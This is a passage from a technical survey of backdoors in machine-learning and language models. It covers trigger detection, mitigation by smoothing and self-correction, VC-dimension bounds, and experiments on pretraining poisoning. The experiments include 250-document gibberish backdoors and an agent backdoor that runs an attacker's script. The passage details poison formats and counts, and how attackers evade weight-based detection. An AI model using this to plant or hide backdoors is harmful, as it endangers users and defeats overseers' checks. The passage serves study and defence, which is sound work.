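A trigger defined by meaning may leave less to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method found only weak evidence of memorisation in this model. Haselhorst and colleagues then trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, and looked for prompts on which the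 two models still differed. Prompts related to the trigger ranked far higher than chance. A defender could use these prompts to guess the trigger if the test set contains something close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups of such prompts in theirs.

The weights can also reveal a trigger without labelled examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared the weights of small backdoored language models with those of a trusted base model. Khilar measured how strongly the weight changes responded to each token, relative to the changes in several clean fine-tuned models. The highest-ranked word was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar describes this as "an empirical instance" of Kaneko's claim, although the method recovers one word of a fixed phrase and does not learn a general verifier.

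An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by penalising the model during training for leaving this trace. In Khilar's test on two trigger phrases, the method then found neither phrase, while the backdoors worked as well as before. Kaneko's definition doesn't cover this attacker, because the penalty depends on the trigger and so gives the verifier a second way to influence training. But the verifier is still a fixed phrase, so a defender who obtained labelled examples could learn it as easily as before.

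## The case that a backdoor can be removed without being found

An owner who cannot find a trigger may still be able to make it harmless. The cryptographer Or Zamir compared this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The owner works out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's behaviour on other inputs, rather than trusting its answer on that one. The attacker had to leave the model's behaviour on most other inputs alone to keep it accurate. The method works only if the correct answers on the other inputs determine, or nearly determine, the correct answer on the suspicious one.

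### Averaging over nearby inputs

In 2022, alongside their undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind called *smoothing*. The bank adds random noise to a loan application several times, runs the model on each noisy version and averages the outputs, which takes only a constant number of queries. If two applications are much closer together than the typical size of the noise, σ, their noisy versions are nearly the same, and so are their averages, however maliciously the firm designed the model. An applicant who pays the firm to change the last digits of the amount therefore gains nothing.

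The averaged model stays accurate only if the correct answer seldom changes over a distance of about σ. This smoothness condition concerns the true answers and the distribution of inputs, not the model. A larger σ protects against larger changes to the input but blurs more of the real distinctions between inputs. The bank can measure the loss of accuracy on test data, but a firm that knows σ can design a backdoor that needs a larger change than σ protects against.

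Smoothing also fails when the firm targets a particular input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that the firm can corrupt the model's answers on the whole neighbourhood of that input. In high dimensions, a large neighbourhood may contain almost no ordinary inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, only about 0.003% of them lie within 0.9 of the centre. A model that is wrong on all of these would pass most accuracy tests, and averaging its answers near the centre would repeat the error.

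### Correcting a linear function over bits

The 2024 paper avoids this problem by querying the model at inputs that are each random but together determine the answer. Computer scientists developed this idea in the 1980s to correct unreliable programs, and call it *random self-reducibility*.

The simplest case is a function that adds up a fixed subset of the input's bits, with 1 + 1 = 0. Such a function is linear. If x + r means adding two strings bit by bit, then f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and therefore

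f(x) = f(r) + f(x + r).

For example, let f add the first and third bits of a four-bit string modulo 2. For x = 1011, the correct answer is 0. If r = 0110, then x + r = 1101. The function outputs 1 on both r and x + r, and 1 + 1 = 0, which is the correct answer for x.

Suppose an attacker has corrupted the function on 1% of all strings, including x. The defender picks a random r, queries the corrupted function at r and x + r, and adds the answers. Since r is equally likely to be any string, so is x + r, because adding x only rearranges the strings. Each query therefore has a 1% chance of hitting a corrupted string, and the sum is wrong with probability at most 2%. If the defender repeats this with 11 independent choices of r and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is about 3 in 100 million. The attacker gains nothing from knowing x in advance, because the defender picks r afterwards.

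The VC dimension of this class is n, the number of bits, because the class can label the n strings that contain a single 1 in every possible way. With a million bits, the VC dimension is a million, but the defender still needs only 22 queries.

By contrast, the functions that output 1 on exactly one string have d = 1 but cannot be corrected. If the attacker moves the 1 to another string, the model's answers on the remaining strings don't reveal where it was. Linear functions can be corrected because the answer at x can be computed from the answers at any one of many random pairs of strings.

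### What counts as removal

Goldwasser and colleagues define two kinds of mitigation. A *global* mitigator outputs an entire clean function. A *local* mitigator takes one input and outputs only the answer for that input, which can be much more efficient. Both can query the suspect model and draw random inputs with labels from the true distribution.

The result of mitigation must be accurate on ordinary inputs and nearly *canonical*, meaning essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender chooses the canonical function, or a distribution of canonical functions, without reference to the suspect model. Training a new model honestly would meet both conditions, so mitigation is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources.

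A canonical answer need not be correct on every input. For the functions with a single exceptional string, a mitigator could ignore the model and always answer 0. It would be wrong on one string, but the attacker could not influence which one. This guarantee is weaker than recovering the clean function's answer, which a defender in the game of Christiano and colleagues must in effect do. But that defender has to do so only on a random trigger, whereas here the attacker may choose the trigger.

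The guarantees require the suspect model to have a low error rate, which the owner can check on labelled examples. They also assume that the correct labels lie close to a function with suitable structure, and that the inputs follow a known distribution. They assume nothing about how the model works inside, so it could be an enormous neural network with an obfuscated signature check. Mitigation therefore depends on the class that describes the true labels, not on the class from which the attacker draws the model, which can have any VC dimension.

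This is also why mitigation does not contradict the cryptographic results on undetectability. An owner with a clean function may find a few ordinary inputs on which the function and the suspect model disagree, but this does not reveal a backdoor, because an imperfect model without a backdoor would produce such disagreements too.

### Functions made of a few parities

The global mitigator works when the true labels are close to a *Fourier-heavy* function. Write each bit as 1 or −1. The *parity* of a set of positions is then the product of the bits there. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are its *Fourier coefficients*. For example, the majority of three bits is

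½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃),

even if the input contains a thousand other bits that the function ignores. A function is τ-heavy if every non-zero coefficient has size at least τ, so this one is ½-heavy. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so a τ-heavy function uses at most 1/τ² parities.

The mitigator queries the suspect model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds every parity with a large coefficient without checking all 2^n parities. If the model and some τ-heavy function h both predict the labels with a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², each coefficient of the model is within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of h. Parities that h uses therefore have coefficients of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all others have coefficients of at most τ/3. A cut-off at τ/2 separates the two groups, so the algorithm almost always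 returns exactly the parities in h, whatever the attacker did.

The mitigator then discards the model and estimates the coefficients from labelled examples. The model could affect the result only through the list of parities, and the attacker cannot change that list without making the model too inaccurate.

For labels of 1 and −1, the model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)², which is 0.17% for the majority of three bits. The method would not work with a much higher error rate, because if two parities in h each have a coefficient of τ, removing either from the model introduces a mean squared error of only τ². An attacker allowed that much error could choose which parity the mitigator misses.

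For decision trees of depth log₂ n, mitigation saves computing time compared with learning, but it doesn't save data. These trees are 2/n-heavy, and the mitigator runs in polynomial time. The standard method for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log₂ n) steps, or 10^30 for n = 1,024, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. But for n = 1,024, the suspect model must err on no more than about 3 inputs in 100 million. To be 95% confident of this, an owner would need to test the model on more than 100 million labelled inputs without an error.

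### Lines through the suspicious input

Goldwasser and colleagues construct local mitigators for functions of real numbers when the inputs are spread evenly over a convex set inside a ball of radius 1 and the labels are close to a linear function of n features. The method for bits fails here because subtracting a random point from the suspicious input x may give a point outside the set, where the model can be wrong even if it is accurate on the set.

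Instead, the mitigator draws a point uniformly at random from the set and extends a line from x through it to the edge of the set. It then picks a second point on this line, choosing its distance from x with probability density proportional to the (n − 1)th power of that distance, so that the second point is also uniformly distributed over the set. Both points are then unlikely to be corrupted. A linear function's values at these two points determine its value at x, so the mitigator extrapolates from them to x. It repeats this for many random lines and takes the median of the results.

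The difficulty is that most of a high-dimensional set lies near its edge. With 100 features and x at the centre of the ball, the two points might lie 98.6% and 99.7% of the way to the edge. They are so close together that extending a line through them back to the centre multiplies small errors by about 90.

The theorem guarantees an answer within 1 of the linear function's value at every x if the model and the linear function are within 1/(20n) of the labels on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of features. With 100 features, that is a tolerance of 0.0005. Making 6,400 queries keeps the probability of failure below 0.02%, however many features there are. The mitigator needs no labelled examples, while learning the function from scratch requires at least on the order of n of them. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the permitted margin.

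An improved version uses labelled examples to measure the model's systematic error and subtract it, so the attacker cannot push the average answer up or down. It assumes that the label noise is symmetric and independent of the input. When the number of features, n, is very large, the errors grow by a factor of only n^0.9, and the method needs about √n·ln n examples. With a million features, that is 13,800 examples, but the theorem's bound on the probability of failure is then still above 1, so the improvement is theoretical for now.

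For a polynomial of degree k, the mitigator takes k + 1 points on each line and fits a polynomial through them. The number of queries grows only in proportion to k + 1, but the errors can grow by a factor of 4(80nk²)^k. For n = 100 features and k = 2, this factor is about 4 billion.

Some of this growth is unavoidable if the mitigator has to recover the true value. In 10,000 dimensions, the polynomial 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre, equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 on all but about 2 in 10^22 inputs. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore extremely accurate, but querying it gives the mitigator no information about the true value at the centre.

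The richness of the class therefore still matters for functions of real numbers. The number of queries does not depend on n, but the model's required precision increases with n, and it increases faster for polynomials of higher degree. For linear functions over bits, neither the number of queries nor the permitted error rate depends on n.

### When mitigation is no cheaper than learning

A mitigator that had to work for every distribution of inputs could not be substantially faster than learning from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. A learner can draw on the order of d·log(d/α)/α² labelled examples, where d is the VC dimension, and treat them as the only possible inputs. It can then run the mitigator on this sample and answer every query from the known labels. A mitigator that works for all distributions must work for this one, and because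 the sample is large enough, the result is also accurate on the real distribution.

The distribution matters for correctness too. Suppose the first bit of an email records the spammer's invisible pixel, and the attacker exploits the unused capacity that Manoj and Blum describe by adding this bit to the true answer. The result is still linear, so the 22 queries would reproduce the backdoor exactly. A uniform distribution rules this out, because emails with the pixel then count as ordinary.

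Mitigation can be impossible in polynomial time even when the distribution is uniform and the VC dimension is low. Pseudorandom functions with 128-bit keys, for example, have d at most 128. An attacker can flip the output on a single input x, which barely changes the model's accuracy. A canonical answer at x must be the same with or without this change, so it cannot depend on the model's output there. The mitigator would have to predict the function's value at x from its values elsewhere, which no efficient algorithm can do for a pseudorandom function.

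### How far this reaches towards neural networks

The suspect model can already be a neural network, as long as its task has the required structure. Recognising objects in photographs is not known to have this structure. If a mitigator queried an image classifier with pixel values drawn uniformly at random, most of the queries would be static, which may have no correct label. There is also no known equation that gives the label of one photograph in terms of the labels of random others.

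Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and support them with proofs, not experiments. They leave open whether mitigation is possible for broader families of tasks, which are common in real data. All their methods are black-box, and they suggest that a defender might do better by using a network's architecture or weights.

Mitigation can protect a well-behaved classifier from small malicious changes to its inputs, but someone has to train that classifier first. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) study how to train such a classifier efficiently when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.

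Their measure of complexity is related to *Gaussian surface area*. For a classifier with a regular boundary, this is the probability that a random input lies within a distance r of the boundary, divided by 2r, as r shrinks to zero. A flat boundary through the origin has a surface area of about 0.4 in any number of dimensions, although the VC dimension of half-spaces grows with that number. Convex sets have infinite VC dimension in two or more dimensions, because a convex set can pick out any subset of any finite set of points on a circle. But in n dimensions their surface area is at most a constant times n^(1/4), which is 10 when n = 10,000.

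Adam Klivans, Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio showed in 2008 that a small surface area makes a class easier to learn from Gaussian data. Their method fits a polynomial to the labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. But that sign can change many times over short distances, so the learned classifier may be fragile even when the best classifier in the class is not.

Smoothing the result can destroy real structure. Lange and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs 1 only in a narrow band between two parallel planes. If the band is 100 times narrower than the changes the classifier must withstand, an earlier method's correction for half-spaces would erase the band and leave a constant function.

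The algorithm instead builds robustness into the fitting by giving the polynomial an extra input, a, that represents a distance. The polynomial's value at (x, a) serves as an upper limit on the classifier's score anywhere within distance a of x, and its value at (x, −a) serves as a lower limit. For these limits to be valid, the polynomial must rise at least as fast when a increases as when x moves in any direction. The algorithm enforces this approximately and keeps the average gap between the two limits small at distance r. It then smooths the polynomial and uses a random cut-off to turn the score into a yes or no.

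Suppose the class contains every classifier for which, for every r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within r of the boundary. The algorithm outputs a classifier whose error is within α of the best in this class, and at most a fraction of order Kr of inputs lie within the chosen distance r of its boundary. When Kr is at most of order α, the running time is about n^(K²/α²), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent. For K = 1 and α = 10%, that is n^100, which is far beyond any real computer, and known lower bounds suggest that a large family of learning methods cannot do much better.

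A bank with trusted data could use this method to train a classifier so that small changes to an application seldom change its decision. The method does not repair a suspect model, and it protects most inputs, not every input an attacker might choose. It relies on smoothness, which differs from the structure that makes linear functions over bits correctable. Changing one bit can flip the output of a linear function of a thousand bits, so smoothing would destroy such a function, while self-correction recovers it exactly.

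Lange and colleagues also describe *testable sanitization*, a method announced in 2026 that comes closer to repair. Given samples of the data and a classifier that supposedly has few inputs near its boundary, the method either rejects the classifier or outputs a similar one that actually does. It works for any distribution of inputs, but the new classifier is robust over a distance that is smaller by a factor of √n.

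## Whether larger neural networks are easier to backdoor

Experiments don't support a simple rule that larger neural networks are easier to backdoor. One backdoor takes about the same number of poisoned documents in a language model with 600 million parameters as in one with 13 billion. A more demanding backdoor works on seven times as many prompts at 4 billion parameters as at 600 million. The limits on poisoned training and run-time detection would imply the simple rule if they described trained networks, because adding parameters generally raises a network's VC dimension.

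### The VC dimension of a network

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. For W parameters in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension d lies between constant multiples of

WL·log(W/L) and WL·log W.

The lower bound comes from a network that stores data in its weights. Suppose each of n weights stores a number with m binary digits. Each input specifies one weight and one digit position, and the network outputs that digit. The digits can be chosen to produce any labelling of the n·m possible inputs, so the class shatters them. The first layer selects the weight and the later layers extract its digits a few at a time, so a deeper network can read more digits from each weight.

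In the upper bound, a parameter counts once for its own layer and once for every later layer. Parameters near the input therefore raise the bound most, and two networks with the same number of parameters can have very different bounds.

For a billion parameters and 30 layers, WL·log₂W is about 900 billion, leaving out constants. But d can be that large only if the weights are precise enough to store many digits each. With 16-bit weights, d is at most 16 billion, and ARC's rule of thumb that d is similar to the number of parameters gives about one billion. The limit for 16-bit weights also applies to language models, which the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues doesn't cover because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

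### An empty guarantee

When d is one billion, the bound of 42dη on the error under targeted poisoning falls below 100% only if η is below one in 42 billion. A model of this size might train on 20 billion tokens, or 20 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If one of those documents is poisoned, the bound is 210,000%, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 100%.

An error limit above 100% holds for every model, including one that no attacker can fool, so it is not evidence that one document would break the model. The matching lower bound guarantees some errors, but on a distribution made of d shattered points with coin-flip labels. Unlike those points, ordinary text has regularities that let a network predict one document from others.

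The guarantee for clean data is also vacuous. Without an attacker, the one-inclusion rule trained on n examples has an error of at most about d/n, which is 5,000% in this example. Networks of this size nevertheless learn from such data. With even one poisoned example, the poisoning bound is larger than the clean bound, so it is vacuous whenever the clean bound is. Kaneko also calls the PAC bounds loose at the scale of current language models.

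### About 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs as models grow. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the *Chinchilla-optimal* ratio, which makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, making 72 models in total.

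The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 new prompts and measured the rise in *perplexity*, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

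The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which saw more than 20 times as much clean data.

In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, at three points in its original training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Four batches of poisoned text were enough whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text.

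Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples to plant the same behaviour. In each case, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. A formula fitted to these runs implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. They caution that many formulas could fit the same range of data.

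### A calculation that fits but does not explain

The dη bound suggests one way to connect this result to VC dimension, though none of these papers makes the calculation. With k poisoned examples in a training set of n, dη is dk/n. If d grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and developers increase n in the same proportion, d/n stays the same, so a fixed k would give the same dk/n at every model size.

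The numbers from Souly and colleagues fit this pattern. Their 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. If d equals the number of parameters and n is the number of training tokens, dk/n is 21,000 for both the smallest and the largest model. (Under the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues, d also grows with depth and with log W, so dk/n would rise slowly with size.)

But a value of 21,000 cannot explain why an attack works, because any bound of 1 or more on an error rate is uninformative. For 100 documents, dk/n is 8,400, which is also above 1, yet that attack failed.

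The runs with half and double the data provide a better test. If success depended on dk/n, a model of fixed size would need four times as many poisoned documents when its training data quadrupled. For every amount of data that Souly and colleagues tried, the number needed was more than 100 and at most 250, so it can have risen by at most a factor of 2.5. The count stays constant even when data and parameters do not grow together, so their proportional growth cannot explain it.

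Two of the combinations almost isolate the effect of size. The 600-million-parameter model with double data was trained on about 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data on about 20 billion. The ratio d/n is four times as high for the larger model, so a dk/n rule predicts that it needs about a quarter as many poisoned documents. The results rule out a difference that large, but not a smaller one.

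### Larger models trained on the same data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model to be a helpful and harmless chatbot and tested four attacks. Only the attack that made the model repeat its private prompt clearly worked better in larger models. The attacks that produced gibberish, evaded safety training, or changed the model's opinions and factual beliefs showed no clear pattern with size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have trained for long enough to show one, and call the effect of scale an open question.

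The clearest evidence that size helps the attacker comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, an October 2026 preprint by Hu, Hu and colleagues. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script controlled by the attacker.

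The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of punctuation that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally in a user's request. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, averaged over three training runs.

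| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than a single attempt is. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a score of 92.7% would mean that each attempt succeeded about 8% of the time. For the smallest model, the figure would be about 0.4%, so size would still have a large effect.

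The poisoned data were the same at every size, but other things changed along with VC dimension. Larger models learn more from the same text and follow instructions better. The smallest model was trained on 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25, so they were also at different stages of training relative to their size. None of these studies varied depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed, which could change the VC dimension with less effect on the model's other properties.

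### Learning a backdoor and keeping it

The two studies also tested models at different points in training. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish during and immediately after pre-training (training on general text). Hu and colleagues report results after three further stages of clean training, so a larger model could score higher either because it learned the backdoor better or because it retained more of it.

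Their measurements during training cannot fully separate these explanations. The attack rarely worked straight after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks. It began to work after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns from example responses, and its success rate hardly changed after that. For the file-path trigger at 4 billion parameters, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

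Earlier evidence is mixed. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and co-authors found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than by poisoning the pre-training data. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived at every model size, while those meant to evade safety training did not.

Souly and colleagues removed almost all of their German-switching backdoor from Pythia by training it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. This was easier than most defenders' task, because the training directly opposed the planted behaviour. Their 250-document result therefore shows how little data can plant a simple backdoor, but not whether the backdoor would still work in a finished chatbot.

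### Room for an extra rule

Unused capacity could explain why clean data do so little to prevent these backdoors. As in Manoj and Blum's theorem, the trigger almost never appears in clean examples, so they seldom contradict a rule about it.

Their theorem does not explain why the number is as low as 250. The number of examples it proves sufficient grows with d and would be in the billions for these networks. None of these studies measured memorization capacity, either. Even the smallest model probably has more than enough capacity to learn one extra rule, in which case making it larger would help the attacker little.

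When corrupted text affects ordinary inputs, its share of the data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data to degrade a language model as a whole instead of planting a backdoor. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

C·η^a,

where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Here the corrupted text competes directly with clean text, so additional clean data can dilute it.

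Both C and a increased with model size. A larger C increases the damage, but a larger a makes it shrink faster as η falls. For example, if a larger model had twice the C and an a of 1.2 instead of 1, it would suffer 26% more damage than the smaller model at η = 10% but half as much at η = 0.1%. Halder and colleagues' result therefore does not mean that larger models are more fragile at every poisoning rate.

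### Faster learning from few examples

Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn the attacker's rule. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports an experiment with 100 poisoned examples and models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as the 770-million-parameter model, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate.

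*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) also found that larger models were easier to poison, on average, across several model families. But larger Gemma-2 models were probably less susceptible than smaller ones.

Souly and colleagues suggest that faster learning could help keep the number of poisoned documents needed constant, by making up for the larger amount of clean data. It would have little to make up for, because in their experiments at a fixed model size, additional clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

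This would reconcile their results with those of Hu and colleagues. If a simple backdoor needs between 100 and 250 documents at every model size, a test with 250 will succeed at every size and hide moderate differences in how quickly models learn it. A harder backdoor that small models barely learn leaves more room for larger models to do better.

### Simple triggers and harder behaviours

The rule that Souly and colleagues planted is simple. Suppose a learner knew that one token out of a vocabulary of 200,000 triggers gibberish, and only had to find out which one. The PAC formula for finite classes gives about 300 examples for an error of 5% with a failure probability of 5%. This is close to Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 only by coincidence, since a neural network does not learn by checking a list of tokens. But the calculation shows that a rule can be easy to learn even when the network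 that learns it has billions of parameters.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor needed far more data than the gibberish attack. A 4-billion-parameter model poisoned with 2,500 documents containing the rare-string trigger produced the malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. About 500,000 documents raised this to 20%, though each number of documents was tested in a single run. Some of the difference between the two attacks may come from the later clean training. Even so, we can't assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

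Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed, so adding poisoned documents raised both their number and their share of the data. Their results therefore do not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for this harder behaviour would stay constant as the clean data grew. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents.

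### Differences within a single model

How a model is trained can matter more than how much clean data it sees. When Souly and colleagues lowered the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples. For a training set of 1,000, the number needed to exceed 80% success rose from 20 at the highest rate they tested to 90 at the lowest. They also found that putting many poisoned examples in each batch made each one less effective. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data.

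Seddik and Seddik give another reason to consider training as well as size. In their model, a unit that points in a random direction can barely detect a trigger when the input has many dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, its typical overlap with the trigger is 1% of the maximum. Adding one such unit therefore helps the attacker little unless training turns it towards the trigger.

The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Some documents demonstrated the backdoor in sample conversations between a user and an agent. Others stated the rule in prose, such as a software developer's note that a certain file path should make the system run the attacker's command. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the backdoor worked on 3.2% of prompts when the documents were demonstrations and 92.7% when they were statements. Hu and colleagues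 suggest that later training overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact. VC dimension cannot explain this gap, because the architecture and the poisoned share of the data were the same.
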